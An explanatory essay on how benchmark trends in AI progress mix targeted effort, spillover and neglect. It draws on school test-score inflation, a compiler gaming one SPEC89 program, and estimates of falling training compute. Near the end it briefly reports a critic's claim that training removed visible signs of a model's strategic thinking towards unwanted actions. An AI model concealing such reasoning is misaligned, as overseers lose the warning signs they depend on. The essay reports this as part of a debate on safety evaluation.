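# Measuring AI Progress on Fixed Tasks When Developers' Attention Has Moved

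## What does progress on a fixed task measure?

Researchers often track progress in artificial intelligence (AI) by giving the same task to systems built in different years. The task may be a set of exam questions, a collection of faulty programs to repair, a stretch of text to predict, or a list of harmful requests that a system should refuse. A reference task is one whose content and scoring stay fixed for this purpose. If the task kept changing, nobody could tell whether a change in scores came from the systems or from the task. Statisticians price the same basket of goods every year for a similar reason.

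Most reference tasks are benchmarks, which are standard tests with an agreed way of scoring. Even when the questions stay the same, the score also depends on the number of attempts, the tools a model may use and the safeguards around it. Anthropic gave an example in its June 2026 report on its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Mythos 5 scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill. Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because its safeguards detect such requests and hand them to Opus 4.8. Using Fable 5's score to measure what Anthropic could build would therefore wrongly suggest that progress had levelled off.

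### Two uses of a frozen task

A capability-efficiency estimate measures how fast the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance is falling. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reach it and record how much compute each one took. If a model from 2022 needed 10²⁴ operations to reach some score and a model from 2024 needs 10²², the requirement has fallen a hundredfold in two years, or tenfold a year. OpenAI used this method in 2020 to track the decline in training compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012.

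An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, describes the same idea using a curve of capability against training compute. Better algorithms or better data shift the curve to the left, so each level of capability takes less compute. A developer's "effective compute" is its actual compute multiplied by the size of this shift. For example, a developer with methods four times as efficient as last year's can train, on the same machines, a model that would have taken four times the compute a year ago. Published estimates of the yearly shift range from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. The essay gives a best guess of around tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

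These figures use the observed minimum, which is the least training compute of any known model that reaches the level. Often we want to know the attainable minimum instead, which is the least compute that would reach that level if people tried with the best methods available at the time. The observed minimum can be far higher than the attainable one simply because nobody has recently tried to reach that level with little compute.

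To check whether safety behaviour has improved, a developer gives each new model the same kinds of harmful requests, or the same opportunities to deceive or to exceed its instructions, and compares the results with those of earlier models. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic found Mythos 5 and Fable 5 broadly similar to its previous models on harmlessness. This could mean that the older models already behaved about as well as the test can measure, that Anthropic focused its safety work elsewhere, or that it worked on the problem but made little progress.

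### What goes into a model, and into its score

A large language model, the kind of system behind AI chatbots, learns in stages. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does so. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Repeat this for every token in a test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average:

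loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token that really came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69; at one quarter the loss is 1.39. Lower is better. Perplexity, a word that often appears in the same discussions, is the exponential of the loss, so these two models have perplexities of 2 and 4.

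After pretraining, models go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and are rewarded for good results, such as a program that runs correctly. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and harmless assistants, and notes that pretraining loss does not depend on it. Two models with the same pretraining loss can therefore differ greatly in what they can do for a user.

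Any one benchmark measures a narrow skill for a short time, so some researchers combine many of them into a capability index, which gives each model a single score. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for about 200 models and 40 benchmarks, using a statistical method similar to Elo ratings in chess. This lets researchers compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Combining the index with data on training compute, Epoch AI estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. The index rests on the assumption that one number can represent a model's ability. It also has most of the faults of the benchmarks it combines, including the possibility that developers have tuned their models to some of them.

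### The questions stay still and the effort moves

AI developers constantly move their staff, data and computing power, so the amount of work that goes into doing well on a reference task can change even though its questions stay the same. OpenAI recognized this problem in its 2020 analysis. It expected similar rates of efficiency gain only on similar tasks, and counted tasks as similar only if they had drawn "comparable levels of investment" in compute or researchers' time.

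*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) provides a more recent example. It fitted trend lines to four measures of capability and found that progress had sped up on three: Epoch AI's capability index, an index of mathematics tests, and the "time horizon", which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. All three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, which developers have explicitly worked on and which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Progress on the fourth measure, built from a benchmark called WeirdML, continued at its old pace. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on conditions like these. The evidence is thin, because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML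 results from before the arrival of reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) and could have missed a modest change of pace. Still, someone who followed only one measure would have missed the acceleration if that measure was WeirdML, or might have assumed it was happening everywhere if it was the mathematics index.

Three terms help to describe what may lie behind such a line.

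**Targeted effort** is work that people do to improve results on the reference task or on tasks very like it. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as fast as possible on fixed hardware. According to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, 36 contributors cut the time from 45 to 1.43 minutes in under two years.

**Spillover** is improvement on the reference task from work done for other purposes. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train its model Claude Mythos Preview on security tasks, and that the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

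**Neglect** means that developers put little or no work into the reference task, so possible gains go unrealised or old gains disappear. After users complained that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote worse prose than the earlier GPT-4.5, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and that "sometimes we focus on one thing and neglect another" (quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality*).

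Altman's remark is unusual because the head of a company named the cause. The Mythos case is more typical because the cause is disputed. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), Beren Millidge doubts that a research breakthrough or larger-scale pretraining was the main source of the model's security skills, and suspects targeted reinforcement learning instead. If Millidge is right, the standard example of spillover is an example of targeted effort, though the test scores are the same under either explanation.

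How far spillover reaches is an open question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report in *MIT Technology Review* in which the central question is whether gains on work that a computer can check carry over to work that is harder to score. In one of METR's newer tasks, models had to design tests of AI systems for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. This could mean that spillover is weak or just that the task is hard, and a single round of results is not enough to tell which.

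Several of these causes can act on one score at once. Roughly,

change in score = gains from targeted effort + gains from spillover − losses of earlier ability

An outsider usually sees only the left-hand side. The sum is rough because its parts interact, since the same hour of targeted work tends to yield more with a stronger general model. But it explains why neglect, which concerns effort, cannot be inferred from a chart. The line can rise for a neglected task if spillover is strong, or stay flat for a task that hundreds of people are working on without success.

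### Neglect, saturation and contamination

Scores can also stay flat because of the limits of the test. A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. As Epoch AI explains in introducing its index, a very good model and an extremely good one will both score 100%, and at the other end of the scale a bad model and a terrible one will both score zero. Scores can move through the useful middle range quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that asks AI systems to reproduce published research results. The success rate on it went from roughly 20% in 2024 to saturation fifteen months later.

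The highest achievable score on a benchmark may be well below 100%. OpenAI audited 27.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair bugs in real software, choosing problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had faulty checks that reject correct repairs, according to findings quoted in a forum thread, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. These problems make up at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model stuck at 84% might already be solving every problem that has working checks.

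Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench takes its problems from public software projects, which many AI developers also use for training, and every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human-written fix. This exposure raises a model's score whether or not the model has become better at repairing software. METR also counts as contamination the relevant ideas that a model has absorbed from published research, which it considers harder to rule out than direct copying of solutions.

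Test preparation is similar to contamination but milder. It means training on data that resembles a benchmark's tasks but does not necessarily contain its questions, and it can produce real, though perhaps narrow, skill. It counts as targeted effort if the developer does it to raise the score. If the developer instead adds exam-style exercises to make the model a better tutor for students, the resulting gain on an exam benchmark is spillover.

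These conditions distort a trend in different ways, so mistaking one for another leads to the wrong correction. Suppose the best models score 60% on a sound test for three years. Saturation cannot explain the flat trend, because there is still room to improve. Neglect might, in which case the trend understates what developers could have achieved if they had tried. If the scores had instead stayed at 98%, the models might have improved a great deal without their scores showing it, and harder questions would reveal the improvement. If the scores had risen from 60% to 90% while models still scored 60% on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, contamination would be the most likely explanation.

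Held-out and refreshed test sets both guard against leaked answers. Testers keep the questions in a held-out set from developers and out of training data, and they replace the questions in a refreshed set from time to time with new ones of the same kind. Neither kind of test gives anyone a reason to work on a neglected skill.

### Where the trends end up

People use these trends to make decisions, some of them large. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that AI able to replace all the human researchers at a leading AI company would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. The biggest influence on the forecast was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. However, one of the supporting methods depends directly on Epoch AI's capability index. It extrapolates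 how much each additional point on the index speeds up software research, and gives July or December 2027 depending on the assumptions. If developers shift their effort and a point comes to represent a different mix of skills, the forecast date changes too.

Epoch AI also proposes using its index as an early warning of faster AI progress. In simulated data, the index could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the real index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Developers were turning to reinforcement learning at roughly that time. An index of this kind cannot by itself distinguish faster progress in general from a shift of effort towards the skills that benchmarks cover.

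The choice of measure also matters for safety, because many frontier developers have committed to choosing safeguards according to measured capabilities, and some now want common limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, describes the plan as a series of limits that a developer would not cross until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss of OpenAI's models on one fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through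 2025. At that pace, models would reach such a limit much sooner than the older trend implied, but a model that improved through reinforcement learning alone would never reach it.

The same uncertainty affects claims that models are becoming safer. Anthropic described Claude Mythos as its "best-aligned model to date", meaning the one whose conduct best matched its developers' intentions. One critic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos*, replied that Anthropic could at most claim new high scores on its own alignment benchmarks. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also quoted there, argued that Anthropic had superficially trained away useful warning signs, namely visible signs of strategic thinking towards unwanted actions.

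## How can targeted effort, spillover and neglect be told apart?

A series of scores cannot by itself separate targeted effort from spillover, or either of them from neglect. The rough sum of gains and losses from the previous section shows why, once its terms have numbers. In a capability-efficiency estimate, gains multiply: if one new method halves the compute and another halves it again, a developer needs a quarter of what it needed before. Counting in doublings turns the multiplication into addition. One doubling is a 2-fold improvement, two are 4-fold and three are 8-fold. The gain in a year is then

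gain = T + S − L

where T is the number of doublings from targeted effort, S the number from spillover and L the number lost as earlier abilities decay. The task improves by a factor of 2 raised to the power of the gain.

Suppose that nothing decays, and that in year one targeted effort gives two doublings on a task and spillover gives one. The total is three doublings, an 8-fold gain. At the start of year two, everyone working on the task leaves for another project, and spillover still gives its one doubling. Progress on the task drops from 8-fold a year to 2-fold, but research as a whole may not have slowed, because the people who left may be making two doublings a year on their new project.

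Other histories would draw exactly the same chart:

| What happened | Year one | Year two |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted effort stopped | 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Spillover dried up | 1 + 2 − 0 = 3 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Effort continued, but new training damaged old abilities | 2 + 1 − 0 = 3 | 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 |

The right response depends on the cause of the slowdown. If targeted effort stopped, a developer could probably restore the old pace by returning people to the task. If spillover stopped, the research that used to improve performance on the task has slowed or changed direction, which is a change in the field. If new training damaged performance, the developer needs to repair the damage. More years of data do not help separate these causes, because each year adds only one observation but three unknowns, which are that year's effects of targeted effort, spillover and neglect.

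Education researchers know this problem well. Ho and Polikoff (2025), in *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education*, point out that a low score can reflect participants' lack of commitment or a lack of support from the system around them. The first might call for higher stakes and the second for more help, but the scores do not show which is needed. As a result, officials and teachers can use the same data to demand more of each other.

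A second series can help. Suppose a comparison task draws on the same general research as the reference task, but nobody works on it directly. Subtracting its gain from that of the reference task leaves

difference = T + (difference in spillover) − (difference in losses)

If spillover and losses are equal on the two tasks, the subtraction leaves only T. In the worked example, the comparison task gains one doubling each year, so the subtraction correctly gives two doublings of targeted gain in year one and none in year two. The method works only if effort on the reference task doesn't affect progress on the comparison task. This condition often fails because effort put into one task is taken from others, which can include the comparison task.

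### How rewarding one task changes the effort on another

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the standard economic treatment of this problem. In its model, an employer cannot directly observe a worker's effort. The worker divides that effort between two tasks, t₁ and t₂, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). Only the first task is measured, as x = t₁ + noise, and the employer pays a wage of αx + β, where α is the reward for measured performance and β is fixed. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a teacher whose students' basic skills are measured by standardised exams, while their curiosity and higher-order thinking are not measured. They assume that teachers will put some effort into the unmeasured part even without extra pay.

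The worker adds effort to each task until the strain of a little more equals the return from it. The effect of a higher α on the unmeasured task therefore depends on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder or easier. The tasks are substitutes if an extra hour on basic skills makes an hour on higher-order thinking harder, say because the timetable is full and the teacher is tired, and complements if it makes that hour easier, perhaps because children who read well are easier to teach to argue.

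A small example with invented numbers shows both cases. Let the cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + c·t₁t₂ − t₂

where the last term stands for the satisfaction that the teacher takes in unmeasured teaching, and c is positive for substitutes and negative for complements. Now raise the reward α from 1 to 1.5. With c = ½, effort on the measured task doubles from 0.67 to 1.33 and effort on the unmeasured task halves from 0.67 to 0.33. With c = −½, both efforts rise, from 2.00 to 2.67 on the measured task and from 2.00 to 2.33 on the unmeasured one. The same bonus starves the unmeasured task in one case and feeds it in the other.

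Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out what reward the employer should set. When measurement noise is negligible and the worker puts some effort into both tasks, their formula reduces to

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is how much work on one task changes the cost of work on the other, and C₂₂ is the rate at which the cost of unmeasured work rises. If the tasks are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward is smaller than the value of the measured task to the employer. If they are complements, the best reward is larger than that value. In the extreme case, the worker does not mind which task an hour goes to. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the worker to spend every hour on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, the employer does best to pay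 a fixed wage, however well the other part can be measured.

An AI developer is in a similar position when customers and investors respond to certain benchmark results and ignore other abilities. In the model, subtracting progress on an untargeted task from progress on a targeted one can misstate the gain from targeted effort in two ways. If the tasks are substitutes, the untargeted task falls behind partly because people have left it, so subtraction overstates the gain. If they are complements, the untargeted task attracts extra effort of its own, so subtraction understates the gain. Complements are also easy to confuse with spillover, because a chart of results looks the same in both cases. With complements, people put more effort into the untargeted task, whereas spillover improves its results even if nobody works on it.

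### Evidence from schools

The clearest evidence comes from schools, where officials attach consequences to a known test on a known date while pupils keep taking other tests without consequences.

From 1996 the Chicago public schools required pupils in grades 3, 6 and 8 to reach minimum scores in reading and mathematics on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS) before moving up. Pupils who failed went to a six-week summer school and retook the test, and those who failed again generally repeated the year. The city also put a school on probation if fewer than 15% of its pupils reached national norms in reading. *Accountability, incentives and behavior* (Jacob, 2005) used the records of individual pupils to compare scores under the policy with earlier trends in Chicago and with other large Midwestern cities.

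Jacob's *High Stakes in Chicago*, published in Education Next, reports that by 2000, mathematics scores on the ITBS were about 0.3 standard deviations higher than earlier trends and changes in the pupil population predicted, and reading scores were about 0.2 higher. The standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.3 moves an average pupil past about 12 in every 100 others. Scores in the comparison cities, including Cincinnati, Milwaukee and St. Louis, stayed roughly constant after 1996. So something specific to Chicago raised the scores, and the policy is the obvious candidate.

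It is harder to say whether the pupils had learned more. They also took a state exam, the Illinois Goals Assessment Program (IGAP), which carried no direct consequences. Chicago had been catching up with other Illinois districts on that exam since before the policy. Its gains on them did not accelerate in grades 3 and 6 when the policy arrived, though there was some break in the trend in grade 8. Jacob's 2005 paper therefore limits its negative finding to younger students, for whom the policy did not raise performance on that exam.

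Chicago improved by roughly similar amounts on both exams over the whole decade, which suggests real learning. But relative to earlier trends, only ITBS scores responded to the policy, which suggests score inflation. Jacob accepted neither conclusion outright. The ITBS puts more weight on computation and the IGAP puts more on problem solving, and some IGAP reading questions have several correct answers. Pupils may also have tried harder on the day of the ITBS and less hard on the IGAP, which no longer mattered.

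On individual questions, pupils improved by 7.1 percentage points on number concepts and 6.8 on computation, but by only 4.3 on problem-solving. The largest gains were in areas that carry considerable weight in the ITBS and that teachers may find easiest to teach. More pupils also finished the test. The share of eighth graders who answered every mathematics question rose from 58% in 1994 to nearly 63% in 1998. Guessing could explain only a small part of the overall gain, because pupils also got a higher proportion of their attempted questions right. The 2005 paper attributes the gains to test-specific skills and greater effort by students. The pupils still learned something, but their gains were narrower than the headline figures imply.

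Jacob also found that teachers shifted away from science and social studies, which had low stakes, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of substitution predicts. Schools also placed more pupils in special education and held some back before the policy required it. Both practices change who takes a test and when, though Jacob calculated that special-education placements could account for only a small fraction of the gains.

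After Kentucky introduced its own exam, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), scores on it rose quickly. To test whether pupils had learned more, RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (1998), by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron, compared KIRIS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that is given to a sample of pupils and has little consequence for any school. If pupils had learned more reading and mathematics in general, scores on both tests should have risen. As Jacob noted in the Education Next article, researchers found that gains on KIRIS were substantially larger than gains on NAEP.

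Teachers' accounts fit this result. In a survey reported in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996), Kentucky teachers credited the early gains in their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity than to improved knowledge or skills. But the state's fourth-grade reading scores also rose on NAEP between 1994 and 1998. The exclusion of some pupils with disabilities had put that rise in doubt. In federal research described in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999), a researcher compared the excluded pupils with similar ones who had taken the state test, and concluded that the gain was as large as originally reported. The gap between two tests therefore measures how much of a gain fails to carry over, and a large gap is compatible with some real improvement.

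Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, compared state exams with NAEP and found considerable score inflation in several states besides Kentucky, including some with quite different testing systems.

Incentives can nonetheless raise scores on tests that have no incentives attached. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 imposed consequences on US schools for their results in reading and mathematics. A study by Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob compared states that first adopted such incentives under the law with states that already had them. *Incentives and Test-Based Accountability in Education* (National Research Council, 2011) reports the study's finding that the law raised fourth-grade mathematics scores on NAEP, a test with no incentives attached, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effects for the other three combinations of subject and grade were not statistically significant,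 and the average effect across all four was 0.08 standard deviations. The study also found no significant effect on science, a subject that carried no incentives.

That last result could mean that mathematics and reading had nothing to do with science, or that schools took time away from science while better readers learned more in the time that was left, and the two effects cancelled out. Evidence from Florida makes the second explanation plausible. Florida graded its schools mainly on mathematics and reading, while its science exam had no consequences. Winters, Wagner and colleagues (2008) estimated the effect of the sanctions on science with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just on either side of a cutoff. Science proficiency rose, and they found some evidence that the main reason was spillover from learning in mathematics and reading. The National Research Council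 left such designs out of its review because they measure the effect of landing just above or below a threshold and cannot give the overall effect of a policy.

Schools also provide a measurement of losses, the third term in the accounting. *Cramming* (2021) examines a rule that let students who failed an exam retake it shortly afterwards, which gave their teachers a strong reason to teach to the test. The students scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on the retest, but only about 30% of that gain, or roughly 0.04, remained the following year. If the cramming had then stopped, yearly measurements would have shown scores falling even though teaching had got no worse.

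### One program in a computer benchmark

Computer makers had the same problem with SPEC89, a set of ten programs for comparing the speed of computers. One of them, matrix300, was a short program that did calculations on large tables of numbers. Compiler writers, whose software translates programs into machine instructions, found a way to reorder these calculations so that a processor could reuse numbers while they were still in its fastest memory.

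*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* gives results for the same computer with a standard compiler and an enhanced one. The enhanced compiler made matrix300, one of the ten programs in SPEC89, more than 9 times faster and had essentially no effect on eight of the other nine. The machine then ran 729.8 times as fast on matrix300 as the VAX-11/780, an older computer used as the baseline, compared with about 30 to 140 times as fast on the other programs. SPEC89's overall score was a geometric mean, so the 9-fold gain on matrix300 alone raised it by about 25%.

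The causes are easier to separate here than in the school studies. The hardware did not change between the two runs, so faster chips cannot explain the gain, and the eight unaffected programs show how little of it spilled over. The improvement was real, since the same reordering helps other programs that do similar calculations, but it was a poor guide to how fast the computer would run other kinds of program. SPEC, the organisation behind the benchmark, dropped matrix300 from its 1992 suite. While that suite was in use, SPEC also introduced baseline rules for reporting results to try to limit vendors' use of "esoteric compiler technology".

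### Comparisons that can narrow the answer

These cases suggest four comparisons that a researcher could make when a line on an AI chart rises or goes flat.

**A fresh test of the same skill** can indicate how much of a gain depends on the particular test. Kentucky's pupils, for example, had prepared for KIRIS and not for NAEP, so researchers could compare their gains on the two. For an AI system, the fresh test would be a set of new questions of the same kind and difficulty, which can expose contamination or narrow test preparation. If the gain also appears on the new questions, the skill is real, but it could have come from either targeted effort or spillover. The new test has to match the old one closely. In Chicago, the two exams differed enough in content that Jacob could not say how much of the gap came from the policy.

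The gain on a similar task that nobody is trying to improve, such as science in Florida or the eight unaffected SPEC programs, gives an estimate of spillover. Subtracting it from the gain on the reference task leaves an estimate of the targeted part. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model implies that substitution and complementarity between tasks can bias both estimates. Several comparison tasks are better than one, especially if some are close to the reference task and others are distant, because spillover should shrink as tasks become less similar. Even then, scores on a comparison task may stay flat because spillover and lost effort cancel out.

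**Equal preparation of all systems.** SPEC's baseline rules partly equalized preparation. A researcher can go further by giving every language model the same practice on a type of task before testing it. If an old model then catches up with a new one, the new model's lead came from preparation that the old one lacked. Any remaining lead has another source, which could be general research or research aimed at the task by means other than practice. Equal practice may not remove all the inequality, because a model that has already seen a lot of similar material has less to gain from more of it.

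Only a record of the effort spent on a task bears directly on whether developers neglected it. A useful record would include how many people worked on the task, when they started and stopped, how much computing power they used and which attempts failed. With those details, readers could distinguish an abandoned task from one on which a large team was stuck. Public contests such as the NanoGPT speedrun produce such records as they run. Companies mostly keep theirs private, so outsiders have to rely on remarks like Altman's about GPT-5.2's prose or surveys like the one of Kentucky's teachers.

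Effort records list the work done on a task but cannot establish what it achieved. A team may have worked for a year on a task that improved entirely through spillover. Some work is also hard to classify, such as a set of programming exercises that a developer built partly for its customers and partly with a benchmark in mind. Records are much more informative alongside an untargeted comparison task. In the worked example, if records showed that the team left at the start of year two, and the comparison task kept gaining one doubling a year, that would be evidence for the first row of the table and strong evidence against the other two.

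## How is the falling cost of a fixed capability estimated?

The training compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls by between 1.7-fold and about 60-fold a year, according to five estimates. Some of that spread reflects real differences in the rate, because the estimates cover different years and kinds of model. Some of it depends on whether anyone was still trying to reach the old level with less compute.

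### Matching AlexNet

The simplest estimate comes from OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020). The paper uses AlexNet's result on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as its fixed level. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained later image classifiers from scratch, mostly using public code with its recommended settings, and noted when each one matched that figure. They calculated the compute each one had used by then by multiplying the number of operations per picture by the number of pictures and the number of passes through the collection.

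By 2019, a model called EfficientNet-b0 needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations. The compute needed had therefore halved about every 16 months over seven years.

By then, hardly any researchers were aiming for AlexNet's accuracy. They tuned their models for the best final result, and those models passed AlexNet's level early in training. Hernandez and Brown say that only AlexNet had been heavily tuned for that level, and that tuning the later models for it could only have increased the measured gain.

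The learning rate sets how big a correction a model makes at each step of training. Under the usual schedule, it stayed high for 30 passes through the training data and then dropped tenfold, and many models reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly pass 31. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the schedule, which often made the models two to four times as efficient at reaching that accuracy but made no meaningful difference to their final accuracy. A researcher who cared only about final accuracy would have had no reason to make this change. But if the compute needed to match AlexNet halves every 16 months, a two- to fourfold gain equals 16 to 32 months of measured progress.

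AlexNet's training, at the start of the period, also wasted some compute. It ran for 90 passes over the data but had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured fall in training compute would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

### The choice of level

The estimate can depend heavily on the target accuracy. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) estimated how quickly the required compute halved at several levels of ImageNet accuracy, this time counting only a model's first guess. It halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy (a little below AlexNet's), every 6.7 months at 80%, every 5.4 months at 84%, and every 0.67 months at 88%, which was about the level of the best models at the time. The slowest and fastest rates differ by a factor of more than ten, and most of that difference arises between 84% and 88%.

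Better methods save relatively little compute at an easy capability level, because an early model can reach that level if its developers simply add compute. At a hard level, the early model might need a practically unlimited amount, so the estimated saving is enormous when compared with what a modern model needs.

It is hard to infer developers' attention from how fast the cost of a capability falls. A steep fall near the best current score could reflect concentrated effort, since developers usually work hardest on the newest levels, but it could also result from choosing a level that older methods could barely reach.

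The choice of task has a similar effect. The tasks that Hernandez and Brown measured had all attracted heavy investment and shown large progress. In machine translation, for example, the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell 61-fold in three years. They warned that well-funded problems may be the ones on which progress comes easily. A survey of algorithms across computer science, cited by Erdil and Besiroglu, found that around half of algorithm families had improved little or not at all.

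To avoid picking one accuracy level, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a curve to the published results of ImageNet models, taking at most three of the best from each paper. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The fit uses each model at the accuracy its developers were trying for, so it matters less that nobody was still aiming at AlexNet's level. But because nobody trains a modern model to that level, the compute it would need is calculated from the curve rather than measured.

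### A curve through language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied the same idea to text. Their measure of performance was loss on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it has read:

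L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from limited data. A, B, α and β are constants chosen to fit the results.

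To let methods improve over time, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

N_eff = N × e^(α′(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(β′(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication and Y₀ is a reference year. A later model performs as if it were larger and trained on more data than it was. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the growth rates of effective size and effective data add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose that effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12. Effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8, and the actual compute needed for a given loss would halve every 8 months.

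Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation and tested each one on models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gave a halving every 6.1 months, and the median across the main versions was 7.5 months. Their headline figure is about 8 months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. That interval corresponds to a yearly reduction of 1.5-fold to 64-fold, which is wide enough to include nearly every other estimate discussed here.

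Ho and colleagues chose these collections because researchers had used them for many years, which made it possible to compare old models with new ones. They list as a limitation that developers do not always test their models on the same benchmarks, but this does not establish that leading developers had lost interest in these two and stopped reporting results on them by the end of the period. Outsiders can fairly easily fill in missing results when they have access to a model, and Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves. In all, they had usable data on about 231 models.

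Training runs that never happened are harder to correct for. Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that the compute required fell by a factor of about 22,000, but Ho and colleagues point out that nothing in their data shows a reduction of even 10,000-fold. To observe one directly, an early researcher would have had to train an old kind of model with an enormous amount of compute, and someone would later have had to match its performance with a tiny modern model. Ho and colleagues add that their results are not compelling evidence that such tiny models are possible.

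### Scores from many benchmarks

The sixfold yearly fall that Epoch AI derived from its capability index in December 2025 also comes from a fitted line:

C = k × ln F + b

The estimate uses the equation C = k ln(F) + b, where C is a model's capability score, F is its training compute, k is how strongly capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, Epoch AI compared models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models in a generation share their methods and data and differ mainly in size. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their day, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

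Only twelve models determine k. Using Llama 2 alone would give an estimate of 4-fold a year, and using Llama 3.1 alone would give 20-fold. The full range is 1-fold to 50-fold. The estimate also depends on which models are used to determine b. When Epoch AI tracked the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9-fold. A developer that wants the highest score may use compute freely, so the most capable models don't reliably show how little compute others could have used to reach the same score.

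Epoch AI also tried a more direct method. It grouped models with similar scores, started with the first model in each group, and tracked each later one that used less training compute than any before it. The estimated yearly falls in compute ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold, and Epoch AI considered the method quite unreliable. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold fall were repeated every month for a year, the total fall would be 5¹², or about 244 million-fold.

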